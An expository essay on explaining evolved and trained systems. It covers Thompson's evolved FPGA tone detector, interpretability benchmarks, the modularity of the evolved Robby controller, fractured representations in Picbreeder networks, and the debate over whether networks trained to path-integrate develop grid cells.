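To find out which cells contributed to the output, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach it. Only about half the cells and wires were on such a path. He then used a form of ablation. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. It repeated this until it could clamp no more cells without lowering performance.

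This differs from the experiment on the 6502, where Jonas and Kording restored each transistor before disabling the next. Someone who tested a pair of kidneys cumulatively would remove one and then find the other essential. Which one was left would depend on the order, so Thompson ran the procedure several times. Some cells in the top left corner had effects too small to detect when he clamped them one at a time, but clamping all of them together noticeably harmed the circuit. To test these cells, he watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray pulses.

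Only 32 cells had to remain unclamped. The number may be small because of how the circuit evolved. Populations of this kind can drift towards circuits that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can harm it.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping the ones in the top left corner had slight effects, such as a stray pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the unused output of another cell, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the detector. Two signals that the circuit used also passed through this cell, but on separate routes. Thompson concluded that these cells must influence their neighbours by some means other than the normal wires, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

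The detector also depended on the temperature and on its exact location on the silicon. At about 31 °C it gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around the two tones. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. The detector worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but near a 60-watt bulb, at 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly, and with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, at 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump up. The circuit could measure time only through physical properties of the silicon, such as resistance and capacitance, which vary with temperature.

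Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The 1,800 bits therefore did not fully describe the mechanism, since the same bits produced a circuit that behaved differently a few millimetres away.

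### How far the detector can be explained

Thompson later returned to the detector with a colleague. They first assumed that its cells were ordinary logic gates, so they could draw it as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. They had no guarantee that the diagram would be useful, because the evolved circuit had several feedback loops and no clock. Digital designers make sure that each gate has settled at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again, usually by using a clock to control when signals may feed back into the circuit.

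The diagram is accurate for the half of each cycle when the tone is high. An OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is. During this half, gates like this interrupt every feedback loop in A and B, and both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Part C also settles and holds the output steady.

The output changes only when the tone goes from high to low, and a single pulse is enough to determine it. Strictly speaking, the circuit responds to the length of the pulse rather than to frequency, although nobody had specified this. It sets its output within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends.

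This is odd because the circuit appears to be inactive during the pulse. Its power consumption falls to the resting level. The researchers sampled a signal from every feedback loop while the detector was working and found no activity there until the pulse ended. They also built a small circuit on the chip to detect electrical blips too short to see, and it found none. Yet when the loops in part A start up again, they begin to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one. Parts B and C convert this brief difference into a steady output.

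The researchers could reproduce that conversion in a simulation. The conversion depends on delays in the connections from A to B and C. The cells without a path to the output all lie on or beside those connections, and clamping them had much the same effect as changing the delays in the simulation, so these cells probably fine-tune the timing.

They could not find the timer itself. A simulation of the whole circuit did not discriminate between the tones, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. They ruled out circulating blips and changes in temperature caused by the circuit's own activity. Their best guess was that an unintended capacitance, somewhere in the silicon, slowly charges or discharges while the tone is high. The circuit's ancestry was consistent with a cause outside the logic. The first ancestor that responded to pulse length had the same logic diagram as its immediate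 predecessor, which did not respond. The two circuits differed in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use.

This circuit is partly understood, although people often describe it as a complete mystery. Someone who had never seen it might have divided the task into timing the input, converting the result into high or low, and holding the output. Recognisable parts of the circuit perform the last two sub-tasks. The circuit also times the input, but no logic gate or group of gates does the timing. The partial explanation still had practical value. Because every high half-cycle resets the loops, the researchers could conclude that the detector was very unlikely to go wrong after hours of normal running, which no five-second test could have shown.

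For a processor, Simon's table of interactions can be drawn from the wiring diagram and be very nearly correct because, as Thompson notes, human designers restrict how the parts affect one another. The wiring diagram of the 6502 was therefore enough to simulate the whole chip. For the evolved detector, a table drawn this way would contain zeros where the unconnected cells in fact affect the circuit, and a simulation based on it failed. The circuits were tested on real silicon during evolution, so selection favoured any physical effect that raised the score, whether or not it appeared on a diagram.

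### Known answers for neural networks

Jonas and Kording suggested that neuroscientists test their methods on processors before relying on those methods to study brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) thinks artificial neural networks would be a better testing ground. They are more like brains than a processor is, and researchers can record every unit and alter any connection, so they can't blame missing data when an explanation fails.

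Such networks have already exposed problems with a popular method, which is to judge how important a neuron is for processing a stimulus by how strongly it prefers that stimulus. Several studies that Lindsay reviews found that the selectivity of single units matters much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists long assumed, and that strong selectivity sometimes goes with worse performance. The transistors tuned to brightness were misleading in a similar way.

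Ordinary trained networks come without a blueprint, so interpretability researchers have built some networks that have one. Tracr, which a team at DeepMind released in 2023, is a compiler that takes a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each symbol occurs, and calculates weights that make a transformer carry it out. Researchers then know which attention head performs which step, so they can check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the right heads. But training rarely, if ever, produces such tidy weights, so a method that works on compiled networks could fail on trained ones.

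InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, addresses this by training each network to follow a known algorithm internally as well as to give correct answers. The training procedure records a component's activity on one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and adjusts the weights so that the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. It also penalizes any effect that components outside the intended circuit have on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but a person still chose the algorithm in advance.

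Lindsay has doubts about testing methods on any system that is already understood. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them, as could easily have happened with the clock signal in the 6502. Simple, hand-picked examples also favour methods that find the kind of mechanism people already expect. She would prefer researchers to apply a method to a network that nobody understands, derive a hypothesis, and test it with a new experiment on the same network. This test is harder to pass, but it can't show what the method missed, which is easy to check when the answer is known, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test.

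Neural networks that run as software avoid the detector's worst problem, because their weights and the rules for combining them specify the whole computation. No unit can influence another through the power supply, and the same network gives practically the same outputs on another computer. But neurons and attention heads may still be the wrong units for describing what a network does, as logic gates were for the detector's timer. Tests like Tracr and InterpBench would be unlikely to reveal this, because their designers assign each step of the algorithm to such units from the start.

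## Evolved programs with and without separable parts

An evolved computer program can be hard to divide into parts that each do one job, even though it has none of the hidden physical effects that made Thompson's tone detector hard to explain. The philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, base an argument about the limits of understanding on one such program. It controls Robby, a simulated robot that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used to show how artificial evolution works.

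### A robot with 243 rules

Robby has to pick up cans scattered at random over a 10-by-10 grid, within a fixed number of moves (originally 200). It sees only its own square and the four next to it, and has no memory. Each of these five squares can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. Robby's genome is a string of 243 digits, one per situation, and each digit stands for one of seven actions. Robby can step north, south, east or west, step in a random direction, try to pick up a can, or do nothing.

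Much as with the tone detector, evolution starts from random strings and breeds the best ones by crossing pairs and occasionally changing a digit. A string's score is roughly the average number of cans it collects over several boards. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated Mitchell's simulation, the best evolved strategies overtook a handwritten one after about 800 generations and ended up scoring 480 points to its 420. A later version of the argument, in Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's *Evolution and modularity* (2013), gives the handwritten strategy 440 points.

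Some highly evolved Robbys use a can as a marker by stepping off its square without picking it up, which looks like a mistake. Suppose Robby is standing on a can, with one can to the west and another to the east. If it picked up the middle can and went west, it would no longer see the eastern can and would have no way of remembering it. If it leaves the middle can, it can collect the western one, see the middle one beside it, go back, and find the eastern one from there.

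Robby also has a way of sweeping a mostly empty board. It follows the walls, turns towards the centre when it sees a can, clears the area (with markers where possible) and returns to the south wall.

No section of the genome is dedicated to the marker strategy. The strategy consists of many rules that evolved independently and differ slightly from one situation to another. The same rules can also be part of the sweeping strategy. Changing one rule, such as whether to pick up the can in one situation, changes where Robby goes next and therefore how useful its other rules are.

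Adding just a few walls at random places made the average score collapse. One likely reason is that a robot without memory can circle an isolated wall until it runs out of moves. Another is that selection never tested some of the rules. On an ordinary board, Robby is never inside a wall and never has walls on two opposite sides, so only 128 of the 243 situations can occur. The digits for the other 115 situations have no effect on the score, and their values come from chance or hitchhiking. Extra walls can put Robby in 34 of those untested situations.

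### From what-if questions to modularity

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen treat understanding as an ability rather than a feeling. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that explaining something means showing what it depends on, so people understand a system if they can correctly say what would happen if it were different. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Understanding a system requires answers to such what-if questions.
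2. Answering them requires modularity, because if a change to one part disturbs the others in ways that nobody can follow, nobody can predict its consequences.
3. Selection rewards performance, and need not produce modular systems.

They conclude that evolution can create designs that no unaided human could understand, and they apply this to functional decompositions as well as to physical parts. For example, psychologists who split working memory into sub-tasks have explained it only if they can infer how changing one sub-task would affect working memory as a whole. Researchers looking for a mechanism in a system like Robby would not even know which sub-tasks to look for.

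The first step is reasonable, but it makes understanding a matter of degree. Many what-if questions about Robby are easy. Anyone can look up what it does when there is a can to the north, and change that action by editing a digit. Knowing about the markers also lets us predict that leaving a can behind gains Robby nothing when there are no other cans nearby. The hard questions are about how changing one rule would affect the score.

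The second step conflicts with Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's concession that brute computation can produce understanding, provided that we count the human and the computer together as the one who understands. For Robby, a computer could easily score all 243 × 6 = 1,458 ways to change a single digit and the million or so ways to change two. A person with a computer can therefore answer what-if questions about a system that isn't modular.

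If correct answers are enough for understanding, then understanding doesn't strictly require modularity. If they aren't enough, perhaps because someone who reads a score off a screen still doesn't know why it fell, then understanding involves more than their definition includes. The first option fits their text better, since they warn against confusing understanding with the feeling of understanding. That leaves the more modest claim that people without computers can track only a limited number of interactions. Computers have limits too, since no machine could score all of the about 10²⁰⁵ possible genomes.

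A system whose parts interact strongly can still be understood if there aren't too many interactions to describe. In the crab's stomach circuit, the effect of a connection depends on the rest of the circuit, yet neuroscientists know that the LP and PY neurons need inhibition to fire one after the other.

Robby is weaker evidence for the third step than it first seems, because its genome has no way to define a sub-task once and reuse it. Even a programmer who wanted Robby to pick up every can it stood on would have to fill in 81 separate digits. The marker strategy therefore lacks dedicated genes partly because of the genome's format. The interaction between strategies is better evidence, but Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen infer its strength from watching Robby and do not report how much single changes affect the score.

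They acknowledge two other differences from living things. The way bodies develop may itself favour modules, and the networks that control metabolism and gene activity in cells seem to be largely modular. They therefore make their conclusion conditional and leave the question of how modular the human mind is to empirical research. These points don't undermine the third step, which is only that selection *can* produce systems like Robby, but that step doesn't establish how common such systems are likely to be.

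### Goals that change and connections that cost

Robby evolved to do one fixed task. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon investigated what happens when the task keeps changing. They evolved circuits of logic gates to compute a function of several inputs. When the function stayed the same, the circuits were highly non-modular. They then switched the function every 20 generations, with each new function combining the same sub-goals in a different way. For instance, a circuit might first have to compute whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and later whether x differs from y *or* z differs from w.

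Under these conditions, the circuits evolved a separate module for each sub-goal, and adapting to a new goal took only some quick rewiring. They also reached a given level of performance much sooner than circuits with a fixed goal. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly changing the goal pushes the population towards designs that are only a few mutations away from a good solution to each goal, and that these designs tend to be modular.

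The changes have to preserve the sub-goals. The blog post *Evolution of Modularity* points out that evolution makes no progress if the new goals have nothing in common with the old ones. It also notes that the theory correctly predicts a lack of modularity in the ribosome, whose task hardly ever varies and most of whose pieces have no obvious function of their own. One example chosen to fit the theory is weak support, but there is also some statistical evidence, since bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks.

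Other simulations show that changing goals do not always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes model hosts and parasites in which the target of selection alternated, but modularity did not increase at any setting, even when only half of the genes were involved. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that modularity also depends on the kind of mutation. Mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength, as many simulations assume, rarely lead to modularity.

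Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen changed Robby's surroundings in stages, from a board without walls to one with walls, then to one with both walls and obstacles. Robby learned faster, but the population often lost its diversity too early to find the best strategy for the final board. Their design differed somewhat from Kashtan and Alon's because the boards became harder instead of recombining the same sub-goals.

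Modules can also evolve while the goal stays the same. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the idea that modules arise because connections have drawbacks. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a longer one delays the signal more. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether certain patterns, which they called objects, were present on both sides of an eight-pixel input, with four pixels on each side. This task splits naturally into a left half, a right half and a step that combines the two answers.

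In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible images a network judged correctly. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, measured by the sum of their squared lengths, but length counted only a quarter of the time. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. To measure modularity, Clune and colleagues divided each network into the most distinct clusters they could find and calculated Q, which compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network with as many connections overall.

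| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to a new goal | 65 | 3 |

For the last row, they took networks that already performed perfectly and changed the question to whether there was an object on *either* side. The modular networks mostly needed to change how they combined the answers for the two sides.

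Adding selection for low connection cost improved performance. Clune and colleagues point out that the resulting networks had fewer connections, so evolution had fewer parameters to optimize. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found networks that performed perfectly both with and without modules. Selection for performance alone therefore does not favor modular networks, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost are modular.

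Modules of this kind begin as by-products of selection for less wiring, something like Gould and Lewontin's spandrels. Clune and colleagues add that selection might later favour them because they speed up adaptation.

However, a connection cost doesn't guarantee that the modules match sub-tasks. In 44 per cent of the runs with a cost, the left and right inputs did not end up in separate clusters. Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no natural halves, in which networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The cost still made networks more modular, though less so than on the divisible task. Researchers therefore can't assume that each cluster they find in a network performs a sub-task. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* makes a similar point about living cells, where clusters of interacting proteins may be by-products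 of evolution with no function of their own.

### Two networks that draw one skull

These experiments changed what selection rewarded. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same output but acquired it in different ways. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring. Visitors could choose whatever looked interesting, and most did not start with a particular picture in mind.

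A small neural network generates each picture pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a neuron's activity over all the pixels also produces a picture, which lets researchers see what that neuron contributes. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections. The neurons used several kinds of function, some of which make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, e^(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that computes it produces a pattern with left-right symmetry.

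Kumar and colleagues focused on a picture of a skull. They rearranged the network that generates it into regular layers without changing what the network computed. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights. After training by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, the second network produced a picture that looks identical to the first.

The networks differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that shows no symmetry until the final layer.

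They then varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the picture remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any feature of a skull, and almost always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the displayed examples to show both networks at their best while still representing most weights, and they published the full set so that others could check.

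They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles the two similar sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the finding in causal terms, saying that two networks can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to intervention. A functional decomposition of the skull into outline, eyes and mouth would fit both networks' pictures equally well, but it corresponds to separate parts only in the evolved network.

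The trained network might represent a mouth as a pattern spread across many neurons, which varying single weights could miss. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once, in random directions. Again, only the Picbreeder skull varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast in two other pictures, and the disorder persisted when they trained networks with a more standard type of neuron. These results weaken the objection, though random directions could still miss a pattern that a more targeted search would find.

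To explain why the networks turned out so differently, Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order in which features developed. The skull's ancestors became symmetric early, between the 20th and 36th steps of its lineage, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on existing features. Gradient descent instead trained the network directly on the finished picture.

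But the comparison changes several things at once. Picbreeder used human judgement, had no fixed goal, and started with small networks and grew them. Its visitors also chose among mutants by looking at them, so a network whose mutations produced orderly changes probably had a better chance of leaving descendants. Picbreeder may therefore have selected for the orderliness that varying the weights reveals, whereas the trained network's loss depended only on the finished picture.

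Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human visitors, using existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the networks that originally produced those pictures. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent, although a network can be bloated without being fractured.

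Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models are also fractured and entangled. They compare the whole skull picture to everything a language model would say in response to any input, because the picture covers every input the skull network can receive. However, the skull network learned from a single picture, while a language model is trained on a vast number of examples of the same regularity, which might push it towards a shared mechanism. They propose training networks on two skulls, then four, then eight to see whether a common structure emerges. Language models also have a different architecture, which could reduce the problem or make it worse.

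Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. Its successor GPT-4 gets such sums right, but they reply that the procedures may still be separate, just as a fractured network can produce a perfect picture. That is possible, but if mistakes support the hypothesis and correct answers can't count against it, behaviour alone can't settle the question.

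Looking inside a model gives better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It kept track of the board with many narrow rules, one of which applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A person would use one general rule for every position. This shows that fracture can occur in a transformer, but the model knew only one game. The effects of changing a weight are also much harder to survey in a language model than for the skull, where a single picture shows them all. A language model has so many possible inputs that researchers can test only a small sample.

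## Grid cells and networks trained to navigate

The two skull networks produced the same picture in different ways. But many neuroscientists have hoped that an artificial network trained on one of the brain's tasks will come to resemble the brain internally. The longest argument about this concerns grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular spatial pattern as an animal moves around.

### Position from movement

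Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat that leaves its nest and runs 3 metres east, 4 metres north and 1 metre west is now 2 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest, so home is about 4.5 metres away, roughly south-south-west. The rat needs no landmarks for this, but errors in its estimate accumulate as it moves. Path integration alone therefore works best for short journeys, as *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* points out.

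Researchers first described grid cells in 2005, in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. Each cell fires whenever the animal is at a corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles that covers the floor. Neuroscientists call the lattice hexagonal because each firing spot has six nearest neighbours. Place cells in the hippocampus fire at only one or a few spots.

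Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are offset from one another, so together they cover every position. A rat has several modules, and each module's spacing is about 1.2 to 1.5 times the next smaller one.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration. Suppose a rat runs along a straight track where one module's pattern repeats every 30 cm and another's every 40 cm. At 70 cm from the start, the rat is 10 cm into the first module's pattern and 30 cm into the second's. No other point in the first 120 cm gives that pair of numbers. If the rat runs another 20 cm, each module adds 20 to its number, going back to zero when it reaches its spacing. The result is 0 and 10, the correct pair for 90 cm. Combinations of cells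 that fired at randomly scattered spots could also identify many positions, but updating them after a step would take a separate rule for each combination.

There is experimental evidence that grid cells perform path integration. Damage to the entorhinal cortex impairs path integration. Removing one type of glutamate receptor from this region in mice disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells working, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington first called such evidence "specific and strong", but they agreed that they had overstated the case after eLife reviewers objected that rodent experiments can hardly isolate path integration from other ways of navigating.

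### The inference from training

The method is to take a task that the brain presumably performs, train a network on it and look inside. If the network's units resemble the brain's cells, researchers conclude that the task explains the cells. That could mean any of three things:

- Learning the task is enough to produce the cells.
- The task explains why evolution produced them.
- The network performs the task by the same mechanism as the brain.

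Each claim needs its own evidence. A network could develop perfect grid cells, for example, and still track its position by some other means.

Most of the networks in this debate are recurrent, which means that their units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. A simple one computes

g(t+1) = σ(W·g(t) + M·v(t) + b),

where g lists the activity of every unit, v is the simulated animal's velocity, and σ is a fixed function applied to each unit. Training sets W, M and b. Researchers give the network a starting position and the velocities along a random path, and train it to report where it is at each step. Afterwards they plot each unit's activity against position.

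Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to report x and y coordinates. Some units developed grid-like maps, though often with square lattices, and others fired in stripes. In the same year, Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature*, trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a smooth (Gaussian) bump of activity centred on one spot. They reported hexagonal-looking units and wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

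Sorscher and colleagues soon argued that the patterns in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. In their own 2019 networks, each target place cell had a ring of inhibition around its central bump, and the networks' units could not have negative activity. These networks developed clear hexagonal grids, all in one module.

Their theory of why this happens treats the targets as mixtures of waves. In one dimension, the strength of the wave with frequency k in such a target is

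f(k) = α_E σ_E e^(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I e^(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the central bump, and α_I and σ_I are those of a wider bump subtracted from it to make the ring. Without the second term, f is greatest at k = 0, which means no repetition at all. If the widths are 1 and 2 and the heights 2 and 1, f is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96, a wavelength of roughly 6.5 times the bump's width. A network that reproduces these targets economically will build waves of about that length. On a floor the waves can run in any direction, and the ban on negative activity favours three sets that cross at 60 degrees, whose peaks form a hexagonal lattice.

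Velocity does not appear anywhere in this explanation, which became the main point of contention.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the type of network, the activation function σ, the training method and the way the targets encoded position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was under 10 cm. To detect grid cells, they scored how closely each unit's activity map matched itself when rotated by 60 degrees. They were deliberately lenient, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold.

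Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. The exact proportion means little because it depends on which settings the researchers included, although they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The comparison between targets is more informative.

| What the network had to output | Grid cells |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | None |
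| Distance and direction | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Difference of Gaussians (a bump with a ring) | Very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes (a bump with a ring) | Often, at suitable widths |

A softmax rescales the bumps of all the output units so that they add up to 1 at every position. Subtracting a wide softmax from a narrow one also gives a bump with a ring, because the rescaling automatically makes the wide bump lower than the narrow one. The papers by Sorscher's group described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes. Networks trained on the version described in the papers did not develop grids, which isn't surprising because a narrow bump never rises above a wide one of the same height, so the difference has no central peak.

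Schaeffer and colleagues then searched the range of heights where the theory allows grids. Of 1,086 runs, one did better than the softmax networks, but two other runs with the same settings and different random starts did poorly.

Even with softmax targets, modest changes in the bump's width could make the grids disappear. The width also determined the grid's spacing, so the networks could not predict the spacing in a real rat. Nearly every network had only one module. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with several firing spots each and a range of sizes, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells.

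So learning path integration is not enough to produce grid cells, and grid-like units can also appear without it. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported such units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They took this as a sign that grids are an effective way to represent information, but it also means that finding a grid doesn't show which task produced it.

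### Sorscher's reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in November 2022, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, that these results were "entirely consistent" with their theory. Hexagonal grids appeared robustly where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. On this view, the failure of coordinate and plain-bump targets to produce grids confirms the theory, because those targets lack the ring it requires. The group read their critics as accusing them of undisclosed fine-tuning. They also defended softmax targets as robust to changes in width, and released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced lattices.

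Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that they objected to choosing an improbable target because it gives grids and then presenting the grids as a result of path integration. They said fine-tuning had never been their complaint. They called the theory an account of targets, not of path integration, and pointed out that Sorscher's group had itself obtained grids from a network with no velocity input.

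They also disputed the new results. Sorscher and colleagues had shown robustness only for widths between 11 and 13 cm, while the original test ran from 8 to 20 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider test with networks as large as those in the reply, the grids were still sensitive to width. The code for Gaussian targets used a more elaborate network and produced square lattices. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, abolished these lattices without harming path integration.

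Both sides think that the structure of the targets largely determines whether grids appear, so they agree on more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues rightly say that their theory anticipated many of the failures, though it doesn't explain why most networks inside the permitted range also fail. But their critics are right about how they presented the work. The first highlight of Sorscher, Mel and colleagues' *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) attributes hexagonal grids to path integration and non-negative firing, without mentioning the ring.

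### What path integration adds

In 2025, *Hexagons all the way down* described the connection between grid cells and path integration in the early networks as weak. Since then, researchers have mostly asked what has to be added to path integration and which features of grid cells it explains.

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration accounts for the shared orientation of the cells in a module. Models that only have to encode position can produce hexagonal maps, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has observed in animals. When the models also have to path-integrate, the lattices all have the same orientation. A shared orientation and spacing are inefficient for encoding position, because any two places that produce the same response in one cell also produce the same response in every other cell in its module. But they allow the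 same update to work everywhere for a given movement.

To show this, Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for position under different requirements. To represent path integration, they required

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x),

so that a given step Δx changes the code in the same way wherever the animal is. They also compared two objectives. One keeps rewarding the code for pushing positions further apart even when it already distinguishes them well. The other stops, so the code gains more from separating positions that are still easy to confuse. With few neurons, the best codes were these:

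| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra separation | Place cells | One grid module |
| Stops once positions are distinct | Cells with several scattered firing spots | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in every case. Grid cells are therefore not the most efficient code for position, but they can be the most efficient code that also makes path integration easy.

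Dorrell and Whittington helped to devise the objective in the bottom row, so they are not neutral reviewers. But Schaeffer and colleagues also used it in 2023, when they trained networks that combined path integration with this objective and several others, and obtained multiple modules. The critics of the original claim have therefore helped to establish a more limited claim, that path integration produces grid cells when combined with a demanding standard of accuracy and limits on neural activity. It is still unclear which limits are necessary.

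Researchers also disagree about what it implies when a model produces grid cells only in a narrow range of settings. Dorrell and Whittington never thought this counted heavily against a model, because the brain might use those settings. They reject the targets with rings because real place cells don't look like that. One of the eLife reviewers argued that researchers bias their own test of what grid cells do if they adjust a model until grid cells appear. This seems right. A narrow range doesn't refute a model, but grid cells found by searching for them are weak evidence that real grid cells serve the task the model was trained on, unless the model also predicts something its designers weren't looking for.

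Another reviewer noted that real modules are less uniform than the theory assumes, because their cells differ slightly in spacing and orientation. Sorscher's trained networks show roughly similar variation, so in this respect they match real modules better than models with perfect alignment do.

### How the position gets updated

A trained network may have grid cells but use them differently from the brain. The leading account of the brain's mechanism came from hand-wired networks, such as the one in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009). In this account, if the cells of a module are arranged by the offsets of their lattices, the active cells form a bump, and the network performs path integration by moving that bump as the animal moves.

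Conjunctive cells move activity from some grid cells to others. They fire on the same lattice as a grid cell, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. A grid cell excites conjunctive cells for every direction, and those that match the animal's current direction pass the activity on to grid cells whose lattices are offset in that direction. Researchers have found conjunctive cells in the entorhinal cortex, and the connections they estimated between the two kinds of cell from the timing of their firing match this offset pattern.

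Standard recurrent networks trained to path-integrate seem to work differently. Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues found that units firing in stripes track position, and that the networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington cite an explanation from Chu and colleagues, who found that these networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. Striped units solve each problem, and the network then combines the stripes into grids because grids help it match its training targets. In Cummins's sense, the grid units have a causal role in matching the targets but not in tracking position. No trained network has yet reproduced the conjunctive-cell mechanism.

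Some trained networks nevertheless predict recordings from the brain very well. Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks of this kind predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Such tests use regression, which looks for the weighted mixture of the network's units that best fits each neuron. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied activity do well simply because they offer more ingredients for the mixture. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

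(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of activity. The ratio is 10 if ten patterns contribute equally and close to 1 if one pattern dominates. Networks with higher ratios had better published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found similar relationships in studies of vision and hearing. A high score may therefore say little about whether a network and a brain share a mechanism.

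Models of separate cell types also don't necessarily work when combined. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells does not produce both cell types, perhaps because the two types need different recurrent activity.

### Efficiency and evolutionary history

If grid cells are the best code for path integration, natural selection could have favoured them for that reason, but this doesn't show that it did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different objectives can have the same solution, and that one objective can have several. We therefore can't tell from a brain's cells what they were optimised for, or whether they were optimised for anything.

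Efficient coding is the hypothesis that neurons represent an animal's natural surroundings economically, for instance with as few impulses as possible. Kim (2022) argues more broadly, in *Evolution as Explanation*, that the hypothesis conflates a functional explanation, that a code has its form because that form serves a goal, with a historical one, that natural selection produced the code. But selection has no goals, and it is not the only cause of evolution, since drift can also fix traits.

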